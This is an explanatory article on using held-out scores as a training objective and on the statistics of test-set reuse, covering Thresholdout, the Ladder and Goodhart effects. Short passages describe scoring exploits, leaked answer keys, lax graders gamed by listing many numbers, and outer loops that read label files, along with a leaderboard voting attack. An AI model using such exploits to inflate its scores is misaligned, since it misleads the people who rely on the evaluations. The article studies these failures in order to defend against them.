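# Training on held-out performance: using generalisation scores as an objective and keeping the test honest

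## What it means to train on a held-out score

A held-out score measures how well a trained model performs on data that its builders kept out of training. People usually use it to estimate how the model will do on new data. Training on a held-out score means using that estimate as an objective. Some process changes how the model learns, measures the resulting score, and makes further changes to raise it. The process may be an optimisation algorithm, a second neural network, an AI agent that writes code, or a team of engineers.

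### Training, validation and test data

Machine learning practitioners usually divide their data into three parts. They fit the model's parameters to the training set. They use the validation set to make choices that fitting leaves open, such as the model's size and when to stop training. They use the test set for the final estimate of the model's performance. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares the validation set to a mock exam and the test set to a college entrance exam, which the candidate sits once. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces what may be the first use of data splitting to Woody Bledsoe, who fitted his character recogniser to handwriting from 40 people and tested it on handwriting from ten others.

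The test set is used only once to keep its score unbiased. If nobody consulted the test data in building a model, chance may push its test score up or down, but the errors cancel on average. The score becomes biased if the model was chosen by comparing scores on the same data, because winning models tend to have benefited from chance. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates this with classifiers that label a new case by a vote among its K most similar training cases. The validation loss is unbiased for any K fixed in advance, but biased for a K picked because its validation loss was lowest. A "test set" that helped to decide between two models has therefore become a validation set. According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a test set loses its status once any of its results changes a later decision.

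Practice has rarely been so strict. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that statisticians recommended locking test sets in a vault, while machine learning researchers put them on the internet. In 1973 Richard Duda and Peter Hart used the phrase "training on the testing data" for a long series of refinements guided by repeated tests on the same examples. They were describing a mistake that people made without noticing, but the builders of many current systems do it deliberately. A model can lower its training loss by memorising, which makes that loss a poor guide to how to train it, so builders use the held-out score as the closest available proxy for what they want.

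### The inner learner and the outer loop

The set-up has two levels. The inner learner is the model, which trains in the ordinary way on training data. Write $\phi$ for whatever someone must settle before that training starts: the mix of data, the reward function, the learning rate and other hyperparameters, or the training code itself. Training under $\phi$ produces parameters $\theta^*(\phi)$. The outer loop then looks for the $\phi$ that maximises

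$$J(\phi) = \mathrm{Perf}\big(\theta^*(\phi);\, D_{\text{held-out}}\big),$$

where Perf is an accuracy, a success rate or some other measure of performance. The notation follows Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, who train one language model to write reward functions for another. Strictly, $\theta^*$ stands for the best parameters that training could find. In practice it is wherever the model has got to when a fixed training budget runs out, and a single value of $J$ can cost a whole training run.

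The inner learner never trains on the held-out examples. It gets information about them only through $\phi$, and how much it can get depends on what $\phi$ is. A program can contain the answers themselves, while a single number that sets the strength of a penalty can carry very little information.

Training on a held-out score resembles the way a French tutor might refine her lesson plan. Each term she teaches a new class from the same textbook under a new plan, then sets the same mock exam. She keeps whatever raises the class average and builds the next term's plan on it. The students are the inner learner, the lesson plan is $\phi$, and the tutor is the outer loop. Statisticians use the term adaptive reuse for querying one held-out set repeatedly, as she does, with each new candidate depending on the earlier answers.

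### Turning a score into an update

One way to improve $\phi$ is to differentiate through training. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018) gives ridge regression as an example, a linear model with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. Here training has an exact solution, $w(\lambda) = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$, and so does the effect of the penalty on the trained weights:

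$$\frac{dw}{d\lambda} = -(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}\, w(\lambda).$$

The chain rule turns this into the slope of the validation error with respect to $\lambda$, and the outer loop uses that slope to move $\lambda$ towards lower error. Neural networks have no such closed form. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the substitutes. Unrolling applies the chain rule backwards through the recorded training steps, while implicit differentiation starts from the condition that the training loss has zero gradient at the trained parameters. The quality of both resulting gradients depends on the optimiser and on when training stopped. Both methods also need a continuous $\phi$ and a smooth score, so this line of work usually optimises validation loss rather than accuracy.

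A reward function written out as a formula cannot move by an infinitesimal amount. For such cases there is the reward-weighted update, which makes a proposal more likely in proportion to the score it earned. A proposer with parameters $\psi$ assigns each possible $\phi$ a probability $\pi_\psi(\phi)$. Let $v(\phi)$ be the held-out score of the model trained under $\phi$. The gradient of the expected score is then

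$$\nabla_\psi\, \mathbb{E}[v(\phi)] = \mathbb{E}\big[v(\phi)\, \nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(\phi)\big].$$

Computing the right-hand side requires only sampled proposals and their scores, with no derivative of the training run. Cheng and colleagues sample several proposals at a time and weight each by its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four proposals score 60, 62, 64 and 70, their weights are about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and +1.6, and the proposer shifts towards the last. Scores of 64.0, 64.2, 64.4 and 65.0 would give the same weights, even though differences that small are mostly noise on a few hundred held-out examples.

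The crudest method, which human researchers also follow by hand, is to keep the best candidate and discard the rest. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sets out this rule for AI agents but reports no experiments. Its candidates are procedures for improving an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a language model. An outer loop runs each candidate on every task in a set, averages the final scores, and keeps the candidate if its average is higher than the best so far. A language model then reads the history of attempts and proposes the next candidate. The rule needs no derivatives or probabilities, so it works on arbitrary code.

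The field has no single name for this practice. Researchers who tune hyperparameters or learn across many tasks call it bilevel optimisation or meta-learning. *Far-HO* (2018), a software package for both, includes a table that lists "validation error", "meta-training error" and "outer objective" as equivalent terms. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also uses the term bilevel optimisation, and its outer loop adjusts the reward that a language model trains on. Reinforcement learning papers may call the validation score a reward. The informal term is hill-climbing. The textbook's history of benchmarks cites its use in an account of speech recognition research in the 1980s, when researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year began to test themselves every hour.

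The term "test set" can mislead in meta-learning, because it can refer to data that the outer loop routinely trains on. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) defines the meta-training objective as a loss on each task's own test set. An honest final test therefore requires whole tasks that the outer loop has never used.

### Search, selection and the sealed test

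It is therefore safer to name held-out data by its use. The search split provides the score that guides the outer loop. The selection split is separate held-out data, used once to choose among the candidates the search produced. The sealed test set influences neither search nor selection and is used only for the final report.

The search inflates some candidates' scores more than others, so a ranking on the search split partly reflects luck. The selection split gives a fairer comparison because its examples are fresh. But the winning score is still the highest of several noisy scores, and *BRIDGE* (2026), a proposal for vetting updates to clinical models, explains why such a score is on average higher than what the candidate would achieve on new data. The sealed set is therefore needed to estimate the winner's performance.

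Many projects use one validation set for both search and selection. Cheng and colleagues hold out a fifth of their training data and use scores on it to reward the proposer and, in the simpler version of their method, to choose the best reward function from the last round. They then train a fresh model with that function and report its score on test data that was not used in the search, rather than the validation score. Using the same data for search and selection can make them miss a better candidate, but it does not bias the result they publish.

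*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes a small project, an AI agent for business data, that kept its validation and test tasks separate. Its developers used 80 validation tasks repeatedly to set a threshold, check corrections to the scoring and compare designs, and they label every validation figure optimistic. They fixed their metrics and analysis in advance, ran each system once on 80 test tasks, and declared the test split "spent". As a result, any difference too small to detect on those 80 tasks stays unresolved. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) makes a larger sacrifice. Its researchers developed everything on 2,121 of their 4,242 survey respondents and are keeping the other half for one run after peer review.

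Within their working half, those researchers use nested cross-validation. They choose a modelling pipeline on inner splits of the data and evaluate it on outer splits, so that each respondent's data is eventually used for evaluation. This makes good use of scarce data, but *Model validation in machine learning* points out that the outer splits are no longer an independent test if someone redesigns the pipeline after looking at the outer results.

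### What an average can hide

A held-out score is nearly always an aggregate, such as a mean over examples, tasks or domains. An outer loop that maximises a mean can improve performance on some of these while making it worse on others.

Cheng and colleagues report test results that show such a trade. They trained a small language model on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). With a reward for correct answers alone, the model solved 82.6% of GSM8K and 58.8% of MATH. Adding a reward for putting the answer in the required format raised GSM8K to 86.4% and lowered MATH to 55.9%. The plain average of the two domains rose from 70.7% to 71.2%, so an outer loop maximising that average would adopt the format reward. The worst-domain score, which is the lower of the two, fell by 2.9 points, so an outer loop maximising that score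 would reject it.

The score also depends on how the mean is taken. If the held-out set had three MATH problems for every GSM8K problem, and the score were a mean over problems, the same change would lower the score from 64.8 to 63.5. Whether the change counted as an improvement would then depend on how many examples happened to be available in each domain, even though nobody had decided that it should.

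The worst-domain score also has drawbacks. It uses examples from only one domain, so it is noisier than a mean over all domains, and it ignores differences above the minimum. Two other reward functions in the same experiment both score 60.2% on MATH, so their worst-domain scores are equal even though they score 87.0% and 87.6% on GSM8K. If one domain is harder than the rest, the outer loop will optimise for that domain alone. Combining rankings instead of scores has problems too. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems compares multi-task benchmarks to voting systems and notes that adding weak models can change the order of the leading ones.

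### Three ways the score can fail

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law is usually quoted in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording doesn't specify how or how quickly the measure goes bad, and formal versions differ on both. For held-out scores, it helps to separate three failures because they have different remedies.

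**Sample overfitting** occurs when a score is high on these particular held-out examples but not on fresh ones from the same source. If the French tutor's lesson plans are chosen by their scores on the same mock paper term after term, the winning plan will eventually be one that happens to dwell on the verbs in that paper, and the class average will drop back on a new paper by the same examiners. On a test of 200 cases, the score of a classifier that is right 86% of the time varies by about 2.5 points either way through chance. *Model validation in machine learning* calculates that the best of 50 independent scores of this kind will average 91.2%, even if all the candidates are equally good. In its worked example, choosing among 50 candidates on a 200-case test set produced a reported accuracy of 92.0%, while choosing on development data only and then testing once on a locked set of 200 other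 cases gave 86.0%.

**Target mismatch** occurs when a score is accurate for the tested distribution but not for the situations one cares about. The tutor's students might do equally well on every paper those examiners could write and still be unable to follow a conversation in Lyon. Testing them on more of those papers would not reveal the problem. Hoppmann and Scholz give the example of a classifier that separates cats from dogs. Its test set contains no horses, so the score doesn't measure whether it can tell cats from horses. Data from a different source or task type than the training data is called out-of-distribution, and whoever builds the test set decides whether to include any. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* recounts how this choice was made for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that was a standard benchmark for decades. In the source data, Census Bureau employees had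 written the training digits and high-school students the test digits, but MNIST's creators shuffled the two groups together before splitting them again. An MNIST score therefore measures performance on more digits from the same mixture, whereas a score on the original split would have measured how well a model carries over from one population of writers to another.

**A scoring exploit** is a high score obtained through a leak, a shortcut or a flaw in the scoring rather than by solving the task. If the longest option on the tutor's multiple-choice paper is usually right, a lesson plan that teaches students to pick the longest option will score higher than one that teaches French. If the answer key has leaked, a plan that has students memorise it will score higher still. The machine learning counterpart of the leaked key is data leakage, which *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025)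 defines as training with information that would not be available in real use. A scoring rule can also be exploitable even when there is a good reason for it. Cheng and colleagues let their proposer build rewards from several components, one of which checks whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the output, so that right answers in the wrong format get credit. Their held-out score requires a proper match. If it had used the looser check, a model could have scored well by listing many numbers.

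The common diagnostic is the validation-test gap, the score on the data that guided the search minus the score on a sealed test set. It detects sample overfitting well if the sealed set is large enough to keep noise in its score small. For the other two failures, the gap can be zero even when the score is worthless. Students whose tutor taught them to pick the longest answer will do just as well on a sealed exam by the same examiners if the right answer still tends to be the longest.

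## How often a held-out set can be reused: the statistical theory

How fast a held-out set loses its value depends on how people reuse it. Ten thousand examples are enough to judge a million models to within about three percentage points, provided the models were all chosen before any were scored. If earlier scores influence later models, a thousand scores on the same examples can be enough to produce a score ten points too high.

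### Models fixed in advance

Suppose that $k$ models exist before anyone consults the held-out set, which consists of $n$ independent draws from one source. Each model's score is the fraction of examples it gets right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent values strays from its expectation, limits the chance that a given model's score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2\exp(-2\varepsilon^2 n)$. The union bound says that the chance of at least one failure is no larger than the sum of the individual chances. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, combine the two:

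$$\Pr\{\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon\} \le 2k\exp(-2\varepsilon^2 n).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 10,000 examples, 1,000 models and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 2.3 points. With 95% confidence, all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 points of their true values. This includes the highest score, so the bound also limits how much luck can inflate it. The bound would be 1.4 points for a single model and 3.0 for a million. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

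A hyperparameter grid fixed before the first run meets the condition, but an outer loop that uses each score to propose the next candidate violates it.

### What adaptive reuse changes

The standard counterexample uses coin flips as labels, so every model's true accuracy is 50%. An analyst submits 1,000 random lists of guesses for the 10,000 held-out examples and receives a score for each list. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) describes a version in which the analyst keeps every list that scored above 50%, flips every guess in the lists that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote of the resulting lists on each example.

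A random list typically gets about 40 more or 40 fewer than 5,000 examples right, so after the inversions each list gets about 5,040 right, or 50.4%. When the 1,000 lists vote on an example, about 504 votes are expected to be correct, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is right when more than 500 votes are correct, which happens about 60% of the time. The combined list therefore scores about 60% on the held-out set, but it still scores 50% on fresh examples because the analyst has learned nothing about their labels.

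The same calculation works for any $n$ and $k$. A corrected list has an average edge of $1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$ over a coin flip. Summed over $k$ votes the edge grows in proportion to $k$, while the random spread of the vote grows only as $\sqrt{k}$, so the expected lead is $\sqrt{2k/(\pi n)}$ standard deviations. While $k$ is much smaller than $n$, this gives

$$\text{apparent accuracy} \approx \frac12 + \frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

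For $n = 10{,}000$, the full calculation gives the following figures.

| Number of scores $k$ | Error bound if the models are fixed in advance | Error that the vote produces |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 10.0 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 28.8 points |
| 100,000 | 2.8 points | 49.4 points |

The union bound holds for the 1,000 random lists, because the analyst could have written them all down in advance, but not for the 1,001st, the vote. Hoeffding's inequality requires the model to be independent of the examples used to test it, and the analyst built the vote from scores on those examples. The bound can still cover the vote if it counts all $2^{1000}$ models that the scores might have led to, but that replaces the logarithm of $k$ with a term proportional to $k$ and loosens the bound to about 19 points.

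An analyst who wants to cheat can do better than voting by changing one answer at a time and watching the score, which reveals every label after about $n$ submissions. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, cite methods that need only on the order of $n/\log n$. The vote is more worrying because honest practitioners also routinely combine the models or features that did well on validation data. The attack's combination rule is close to that of boosting, a common way of merging weak classifiers.

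Rounding the scores helps little. Blum and Hardt show that the vote still works if each reported score is off by as much as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is one percentage point for 10,000 examples. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, reported scores to five decimal places. Rounding that finely would have offered no protection for any test set smaller than ten billion examples.

Tasks with many possible answers are harder to overfit. Feldman and colleagues prove that with $m$ equally likely classes, an attacker needs at least on the order of $m$ times as many queries for the same gain as on a yes-or-no task. They also attacked ImageNet, an image classification benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes, starting from a model with about 75% accuracy and using its predictions to narrow down the likely labels. Their best attempt gained about 3 points from 5,000 queries,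 whereas the vote on 50,000 coin-flip labels would gain about ten. Worst-case rates describe what an analyst could do, but *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that popular benchmarks have stayed useful despite years of reuse.

### Thresholdout

Researchers in the empirical sciences can prevent adaptive overfitting through pre-registration, which means committing to an analysis before they see the data. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) argues that pre-registration is generally too restrictive for complex data analysis, and proposes controlling what the analyst learns from the held-out set instead.

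Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give the algorithm, which they call Thresholdout. The analyst may do anything with the training set but can reach the held-out set only by sending queries to the algorithm. A query is any function that assigns each example a number between 0 and 1, such as whether a certain model classifies it correctly. The operator sets a threshold $T$, a noise level and a budget $B$. For each query, the algorithm does the following:

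1. It computes the query's average on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. It compares the gap between them with $T$ plus some random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training average, unchanged.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out average with fresh noise added, reduces the budget by one, and redraws part of the noise in the threshold.
5. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

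With a threshold of four points, if a model scores 70% on training data and 68% on held-out data, the analyst will usually receive the answer 70% and learn only that the two scores roughly agree. If a model scores 95% and 68%, the analyst receives an answer near 68%, which uses up one unit of the budget.

The guarantee covers all $m$ queries at once. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer given before the analyst has overfitted the training set $B$ times is within $\tau$ of the true value, provided that the held-out set has at least

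$$n = O\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right)\cdot \min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau)}\right\}$$

examples. The factor in front is, up to a constant, what $m$ queries fixed in advance would need. Queries that agree with the training data are therefore almost free, and the analyst can ask exponentially many of them. The number of queries that overfit has to stay below roughly $n^2$.

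These rates leave out large constants. For 1,000 queries, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof gives about 6.9 million held-out examples for a budget of one. A fresh test set for each of the 1,000 models would take about 2.1 million examples in total. Dwork and colleagues say the parameter values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their experiment.

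In that experiment, an analyst selects attributes and builds a classifier from them. The training and held-out sets each contain 10,000 records, with 10,000 attributes per record. In the first version, all attributes are random noise and the labels are coin flips. The analyst measures how each attribute correlates with the label and keeps those whose correlation has the same sign on both sets and exceeds a minimum size on both. She then picks the remaining attributes with the largest training correlations and combines them into a classifier by voting. With 500 attributes, her classifier appears to be more than 63% accurate on both sets, averaged over 100 runs, although its true accuracy is 50%. She could not have detected the problem by comparing the two scores, because she had used both sets to pick the attributes.

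When the analyst accessed the held-out set through Thresholdout, with a threshold of four points, the overfitting to it essentially disappeared. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to four points, because the algorithm returns the training score whenever the two scores are that close. A second version of the experiment tested whether Thresholdout also hides real patterns. Twenty attributes now carried a weak signal, enough for a perfect analyst to reach about 61% accuracy, and the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier. The demonstration used synthetic data, one simple strategy and a different kind of noise from the one in the proof.

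Thresholdout is poorly suited to models that memorise their training data. A neural network with 100% training accuracy and 80% held-out accuracy fails the comparison between the two on every query, and each failure uses up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the candidate estimate need not come from the training set. An operator could take it from a second held-out set instead, but this would require more data.

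### Why privacy protects against overfitting

The proof behind Thresholdout comes from differential privacy, a definition that computer scientists developed for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any member of it. A randomised algorithm $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

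$$\Pr[A(S)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in O].$$

For small $\varepsilon$, replacing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. But overfitting requires a result that depends heavily on the particular records in the sample.

A short argument makes this precise. Suppose a private algorithm looks at a sample $S$ and outputs a model. Take one example $x$ from the sample and one fresh example $x'$ from the same source, and swap them. The new sample is just as likely as the old one, and $x$ is now the fresh example. By the definition of privacy, the swap changes the probabilities of the possible models by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. The model's expected score on an example inside its sample can therefore exceed its expected score on an outside example by at most that factor. Averaging over all the examples gives

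$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score on the sample}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{true score}].$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the expected overfitting is at most about one percentage point. This version bounds only the average, but Dwork and colleagues use stronger theorems that bound the probability of a large gap.

Many algorithms are stable in a similar sense, but differential privacy has two properties that matter for adaptive reuse. First, whatever the analyst does with a private answer, including designing the next query, reveals nothing further about the data. Second, a sequence of private steps is itself private, with a larger $\varepsilon$. Adding the values of $\varepsilon$ gives a total of $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ steps, and a finer analysis gives a total that grows roughly as $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$. Earlier notions of stability lack the second property, so a sequence of stable steps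 can be unstable.

The second property explains how much noise helps. Adding noise of size $\sigma$ to an average over $n$ examples makes one answer private with $\varepsilon$ of about $1/(\sigma n)$. After $k$ answers, the total $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{k}/(\sigma n)$, and the analyst can overfit by about that much. The overall error is this overfitting plus the noise $\sigma$. More noise reduces the overfitting, and the two terms balance when $\sigma$ is about $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. Apart from logarithmic factors, this is the rate that Feldman and colleagues give for noisy answers, compared with $\sqrt{k/n}$ for exact ones, so asking 16 times as many questions doubles the error instead of quadrupling it.

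### The Ladder

A competition leaderboard has a narrower purpose than Thresholdout, because it shows only each team's best score so far and nobody needs an accurate estimate for every failed attempt. Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, uses this. The operator chooses a step size $\eta$. If a new submission beats the team's published score by more than $\eta$, the leaderboard shows the new score rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it shows the old score again. With a step of one point and a published score of 80%, submissions that score 79%, 80.3% and 80.9% all leave the published score at 80%, so the team can't tell which of them did best.

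Blum and Hardt measure accuracy by the leaderboard error, the largest gap at any time between the published score and the true score of the best model submitted up to then. After $k$ adaptive submissions, the Ladder keeps it to

$$O\!\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right).$$

The proof uses the union bound. A published score can rise at most about $1/\eta$ times, so few histories of the leaderboard are possible, and each history determines a given analyst's next model. The logarithm of the number of possible models is therefore about $1/\eta$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For those models the union bound gives an error of about $\sqrt{1/(\eta n)}$, and rounding adds about $\eta$. These two errors are equal when $\eta$ is about $n^{-1/3}$.

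The bound shrinks only with the cube root of the number of examples, so Zheng estimates that precision of 0.1 takes about a thousand examples and precision of 0.01 about a million. With 1,000 submissions and 10,000 examples, his slightly tighter version of the bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, an error of no more than about 14 points. The voting attack gains only ten points on an unprotected leaderboard of that size, so the guarantee has little practical value there. It becomes useful for longer searches, because after a million submissions the bound is about 17 points, whereas the voting attack would get practically every label right on an unprotected leaderboard.

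The Ladder does much better in tests than its worst-case bound. Blum and Hardt ran the voting attack against a version that sets its own step size, using 4,000 labels, and the published score rose no further than the best of the attack's random guesses would by luck. Each new record makes the next one less likely, so an attacker who makes $k$ random guesses gets only about $\log k$ pieces of useful feedback. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the replay shows that the mechanism does no harm to honest teams, but not that it would have helped them.

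Zheng found a weakness in the version that sets its own step. That version accepts a new submission if its gain over the previous best exceeds one standard error of the difference between them. The standard error is tiny when the two submissions are nearly identical. If they differ on two examples and the new one is right on both, the gain is $2/n$ and the standard error is about $1.4/n$, so the new submission is accepted. An attacker can therefore change two answers at a time and keep the changes that raise the score. The version with a fixed step doesn't have this flaw.

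Multiple accounts are a problem for both versions. In Zheng's bound, the error for a participant with $M$ accounts grows as the cube root of $M$. Someone who opens a new account for every submission gets the same feedback as on an ordinary leaderboard.

Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may also explain why reuse sometimes does little damage. Analysts who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder. An outer loop that keeps the best candidate comes close to this only if it discards the other scores. Seong and colleagues' rule instead passes on the history of attempts, which can contain much more information than the best score alone.

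### Limits on any mechanism

Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can achieve an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even when the models are fixed in advance. The Ladder's error bound has a cube root instead of a square root. A later variant with added noise improves the error to roughly $n^{-2/5}$. According to Hardt's follow-up, *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), any further improvement would also improve the best known results for adaptive estimation in general, which researchers had been unable to do for some years.

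A much stricter limit applies to mechanisms that must answer every query. Dwork and colleagues cite two 2014 proofs, one by Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman and the other by Thomas Steinke and Ullman. Together these show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no computationally efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about $n^2$ adaptively chosen queries, or around 100 million for 10,000 examples. This matches the noise calculation above, where the error $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ reaches 1 when $k = n^2$.

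The proofs assume an adversary who already knows the true distribution of the data and chooses queries to defeat the mechanism. Honest analysts are trying to learn that distribution, so they may not face the same limit. Still, no general guarantee can exceed the limit without assumptions about the analyst or restrictions on what the mechanism answers. The Ladder gives no new score for unsuccessful submissions, and Thresholdout limits the number of queries that overfit. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) restricts answers further, to a pass or a fail, which allows exponentially many tests as long as the analyst stops after a few passes.

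### Buying fresh data

The alternative is to draw a new test set for each model. Every test is then independent of the model it judges, so the ordinary bounds apply whatever the analyst does with the results. If $k$ models must all be accurate to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, the total number of examples is

$$\frac{k\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

which is $k$ times the number that models fixed in advance would need. In the running example, testing 1,000 models to within 2.3 points would take ten million labelled examples instead of 10,000.

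In *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019) calculate how many test examples a small project would need to measure the accuracy of ten successive models to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence. Testing each model on fresh data would take 380,000 examples in total, compared with 38,000 if the developers had fixed all ten models before testing.

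Their own system takes an intermediate approach. Developers have full access to a validation set but never see the test set. After each submission, the system reports only which of five bands contains the difference between the validation and test scores. This takes 108,000 examples for the ten models. A stricter mode reports only the worst band so far, so the reported band can change at most four times. For eight models at 90% confidence, this mode reduces the number of examples needed from 80,000 to 50,000. After the last planned submission, people label a new test set, and the developers can use the old one for further development.

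At this scale, limiting the feedback needs less than a third as many examples as using fresh data, but still far more than evaluating models that nobody has adapted in response to earlier scores. Using fresh data is simple and lets developers see exact scores. It makes most sense where examples are cheap to produce, or where the outer loop needs a trustworthy score only a few times.

### What the guarantees assume

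All of these results assume that the held-out examples are drawn independently from one fixed source, and that this is the source on which performance matters. Hubis and colleagues acknowledge that data sources often drift over time and that in some fields, including many medical applications, developers can't obtain new samples whenever they need them. If the source changes after the test set is drawn, the mechanism will still give accurate estimates of performance on the old source.

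The proofs also assume that the analyst learns about the held-out set only through the mechanism. Hubis and colleagues rule out private contact between developers and the people who label the test data, who might otherwise email them the test set. The Ladder's guarantee for each team assumes that the team has only one account. The proofs don't cover an outer loop that bypasses the mechanism by opening the label file or reading a log of the examples each candidate got wrong.

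Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantees cover only sample overfitting. They ensure that the reported score is close to the average that the same scoring rule would give on fresh examples from the same source. They don't rule out target mismatch or scoring exploits that work on fresh examples. A model that uses such an exploit has a high average under the flawed grader, and Thresholdout would correctly report that average.

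## What optimisation does to an imperfect score: Goodhart's law in formulas

The worst-case bounds describe an analyst who sets out to overfit. An ordinary search also inflates scores, just by keeping the highest one. The amount of inflation depends on how noisy the scores are and how many there are.

Suppose an outer loop trains 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them on 1,000 held-out examples. If their errors are independent, each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/1000}$, or 1.3 percentage points. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring model will therefore appear about 83.2% accurate, 3.2 points better than it is.

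This inflation grows slowly with the number of models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the standard result that the largest of $k$ independent standard normal draws averages about $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ for large $k$. The approximation is too high at $k = 100$, where it gives 3.0 instead of 2.5. By the exact calculation, luck adds 1.9 points to the best of 10 equally good models, 4.1 to the best of 1,000 and 4.9 to the best of 10,000. Four times as many held-out examples would halve these gains. Real models also tend to fail on the same examples, which reduces the inflation.

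### How much of a lead is real

Candidates usually differ in quality, so the winner deserves part of its lead. Write a candidate's score as $S = V + E$, where $V$ is its true accuracy and $E$ is an independent error that averages zero. If both are normally distributed across candidates, the best prediction of $V$ from $S$ is a straight line with slope $\mathrm{Cov}(V,S)/\mathrm{Var}(S)$. Because $E$ is independent of $V$, the covariance is just $\mathrm{Var}(V)$. With $\mu$ for the candidates' mean accuracy, this gives

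$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}.$$

The fraction is the shrinkage factor, the share of a candidate's lead that is, on average, real. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the same formula and shows that it holds approximately when the error is not normal but stays within a narrow range.

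Suppose that 100 candidates have true accuracies spread around 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that 1,000 test examples again give a standard error of about 1.3 points. The variances are 4 and 1.6, so the factor is 4/5.6, or 0.71. The best-scoring candidate will score about 85.9% on average and have a true accuracy of about 84.2%. Late in a search, when the candidates are similar, the factor is much smaller. If the standard deviation of their true accuracies is only half a point, the factor falls to 0.14, and a three-point lead in test score implies an expected lead of about 0.4 points in true accuracy. For the 100 equally good models, the factor is zero.

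Testing more candidates still helps under these assumptions. With 1,000 candidates instead of 100, the winner's real lead grows from 4.2 to 5.5 points, and the inflation in its score grows from 1.7 to 2.2. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only effect, true performance would always rise with the score.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. Its example is drafting basketball players on height alone. For held-out scores, a builder can estimate $\mathrm{Var}(V)$ by subtracting the known sampling variance from the observed variance of the scores, and then shrink the winner's lead accordingly. But the correction fails if the search builds its candidates out of earlier scores, as in the majority vote over coin-flip guesses, because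 the candidates' errors are then no longer independent draws.

### Why a larger test set cannot fix target mismatch

A held-out score can contain sampling error and target mismatch, but only the sampling error shrinks as the test set grows. For a model with accuracy $p$, the variance of the score on $n$ examples is $p(1-p)/n$.

Suppose the mismatch in the running example also varies among candidates, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and is unrelated to their true quality. The share of a lead that is real is then as follows.

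| Test examples | Real share of a lead without mismatch | Real share with mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 99.6% | 64% |

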